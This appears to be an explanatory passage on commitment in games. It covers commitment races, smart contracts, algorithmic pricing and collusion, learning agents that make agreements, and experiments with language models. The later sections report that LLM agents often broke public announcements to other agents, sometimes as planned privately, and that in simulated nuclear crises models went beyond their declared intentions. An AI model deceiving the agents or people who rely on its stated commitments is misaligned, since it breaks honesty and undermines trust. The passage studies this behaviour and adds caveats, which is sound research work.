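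Kokotajlo worries that both players may commit before they have thought carefully about what the other might do. A player who learns of the other's commitment will adapt to it, which gives each a reason to commit early. Reading code can make this worse. In the game of Chicken, a program that reads its opponent's code and chooses the best reply will swerve for a program that always goes straight, even one that is a single line long. A driver could instead submit a program that punishes opponents for committing unconditionally, but would have to accept a crash whenever the threat of punishment failed to deter them. Kokotajlo identifies an incentive to commit hastily but does not measure how often real agents would act on it.

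Committing in small steps can reduce the danger. Geffner and colleagues consider a game in which both players get 0 if both choose A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3 if both choose B, and each gets −2 if their choices differ. Player 1 could pay player 2 to accept B. If player 1 chooses B, a payment of 1 already makes B as good as A for player 2, so with a single round of promises player 1 has no reason to offer more. Player 2 would then end up with −2, less than the original 0.

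Now suppose each player can promise at most 1 per round, and either can end the promises at any time. Player 1 can promise another 1 in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and get 4 and 3. If either player deviates, both stop promising and choose A. This threat remains credible because a single round's promises are too small to make either player abandon A while the other sticks to it. Geffner and colleagues prove that a similar procedure works in almost any finite game, though they acknowledge that players may not find the efficient equilibrium.

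The order of commitments also matters when one player advises another. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) considers a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and a customer who decides whether to buy it. The shopkeeper can promise a refund, and the customer can promise to pay for good advice. If they make their promises simultaneously, the total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without promises. If the shopkeeper commits first, the total is at least as high as under the customer's best fixed rule, such as always buying, but full efficiency may be impossible. If the customer commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but there may also be one that is worse than any equilibrium without promises. These results assume that someone can verify the product's condition afterwards and enforce the payments.

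### Smart contracts and the leader's role

A player with access to a smart contract can become the leader in a game that otherwise has none. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show in *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) that a single contract produces a Stackelberg equilibrium. Two contracts produce a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action instead of committing to a single action.

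Such a rule can be worth much more. In the quantity duopoly, an ordinary leader produces 60 and earns 1,800. Suppose instead that firm 1 could let a contract control its output, setting it at 59 if firm 2 produces exactly 1 and at 120 otherwise. Firm 2 earns 60 if it complies and nothing if it does not, so it complies and firm 1 earns 3,540. Without the contract, firm 1 would never choose to produce 120, because that would drive the price to zero.

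Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also prove that finding the best contract is computationally infeasible in general, but a simple contract can still do considerable damage. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe an auction of several identical items in which one bidder uses a contract to get an item for free. The contract bids aggressively unless the other bidders agree to enter a lottery for the remaining items. If they value the items similarly, they do better by joining the lottery, and the seller loses most of its revenue.

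### Pricing software

Online shops already use software that changes prices automatically. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied its effects in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using allergy medicine prices from five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices much more often than others, and the faster ones tended to charge less.

In the price duopoly, a difference in speed can create a leader. If firm 1 updates its price once a week and firm 2 updates every hour, firm 1 knows that firm 2 will respond to whatever price it sets. This makes firm 1 the price leader. As before, the follower charges slightly less than the leader, but both charge and earn more than if they chose simultaneously, so neither has a strong reason to remove the difference in speed.

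A program can also commit a firm to a particular response. Suppose firm 2 installs software that always matches firm 1's price. If firm 1 charges *p*, each firm earns *p*(120 − *p*), so firm 1 charges 60 and each earns 3,600, the most they could earn together. Firm 2 would then earn 4,050 by cutting its price to 45, so it benefits from the software only if firm 1 believes firm 2 will leave the rule in place. In Brown and MacKay's model, simple pricing rules can raise prices even when firms compete without agreeing to collude.

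*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, shows that high prices can arise without even the mild threat that a rule matching every price cut might seem to make. One seller installs a learning algorithm that eventually does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. The second seller chooses its prices to earn as much as possible against that algorithm. Because the algorithm adapts to the second seller, the second seller is in effect the leader, and prices end up close to the monopoly level. The second seller does not need to respond to the algorithm's prices, so its strategy cannot contain a threat.

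Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that in German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only if both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, and could not tell from the results whether the software used threats, fixed responses or something else. The mechanism matters for regulation because a California law in force since January 2026 is aimed mainly at pricing algorithms that several firms share, whereas one firm can write the matching rule above on its own.

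### Agents that learn to make agreements

Zhu and colleagues tested whether learning agents can discover the value of commitment. In each round of their system, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to accept the whole set. If every agent accepts, the system makes them carry out their proposals. If any agent refuses, they all choose freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. When they did not reach an agreement, they learned to defect. Agents trained independently without the system also defected, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

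Zhu and colleagues also used a game in which either player can gain 2, but only when the other loses 1, so no agreement about a single round can benefit both. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals.

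These results do not show that self-interested agents would reach such agreements unaided. In some versions, including the one for the shared fund, training penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than acting alone. The system also enforced every agreement perfectly. Deployed agents would need a way to check that their partners were keeping an agreement, and their operators might be able to cancel it.

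### Language models that make announcements

Language models usually have no such enforcement system, and other agents may have to rely on what the models say they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested how often models do what they announce when nothing forces them to. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, took turns publicly announcing an action, and then chose what to do. The next table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in groups where all five used the same model.

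| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, where the reward depends on the lowest effort | 96.7%, when splitting a restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, where the reward depends on the lowest effort | 61.9%, when one volunteer must pay to help everyone |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when sharing a fishing lake | 98.6%, when deciding whether to visit a crowded bar |

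In the groups with the highest rates, the agents' private plans had already described more than 90% of the broken announcements. When GPT-5.2 agents had to decide who would volunteer, their plans had described only 4.5% of them. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

Breaking an announcement did not always hurt the others. In the restaurant game, the diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal. But each gets 3 if they all order cheap meals and only 2 if they all order expensive ones. Llama agents mostly announced expensive orders and then ordered cheaply, which earned them 2.99 on average. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered expensive meals and earned 2.

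The models also responded differently to announcements. Llama agents tended to order cheaply when others announced that they would, as if the announcement were binding, but GPT-5.2 and Claude agents did not. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents therefore earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements.

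Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents began by announcing cheap orders and choosing expensive ones, but by the fourth round they announced their expensive orders honestly. Their ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still did not cooperate and earned only 2.

The agents were instructed to maximise their own outcome and told that their final choice would be private. Agents in a real company might have contracts, supervisors or a shared understanding of what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

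### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined threats instead of promises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, each side declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match its declaration.

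The models often discussed credibility and commitment, but their threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18% of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne reports that opponents typically escalated in response. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through.

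Claude matched its actions to its declared intentions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels it usually went further than it had declared. GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint, which opponents exploited. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

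The failure of these threats is at most weak evidence against Schelling's theory, because the models had no way to bind themselves. Both sides also moved simultaneously and saw each other's declarations only on the next turn, so a declaration could not influence the opponent's current choice.

The rules also rewarded escalation: the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, but a model that did would have lost territory unless its opponent backed down at least as far. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The simulated leaders also acted alone, whereas people in a real government could reject a model's advice.
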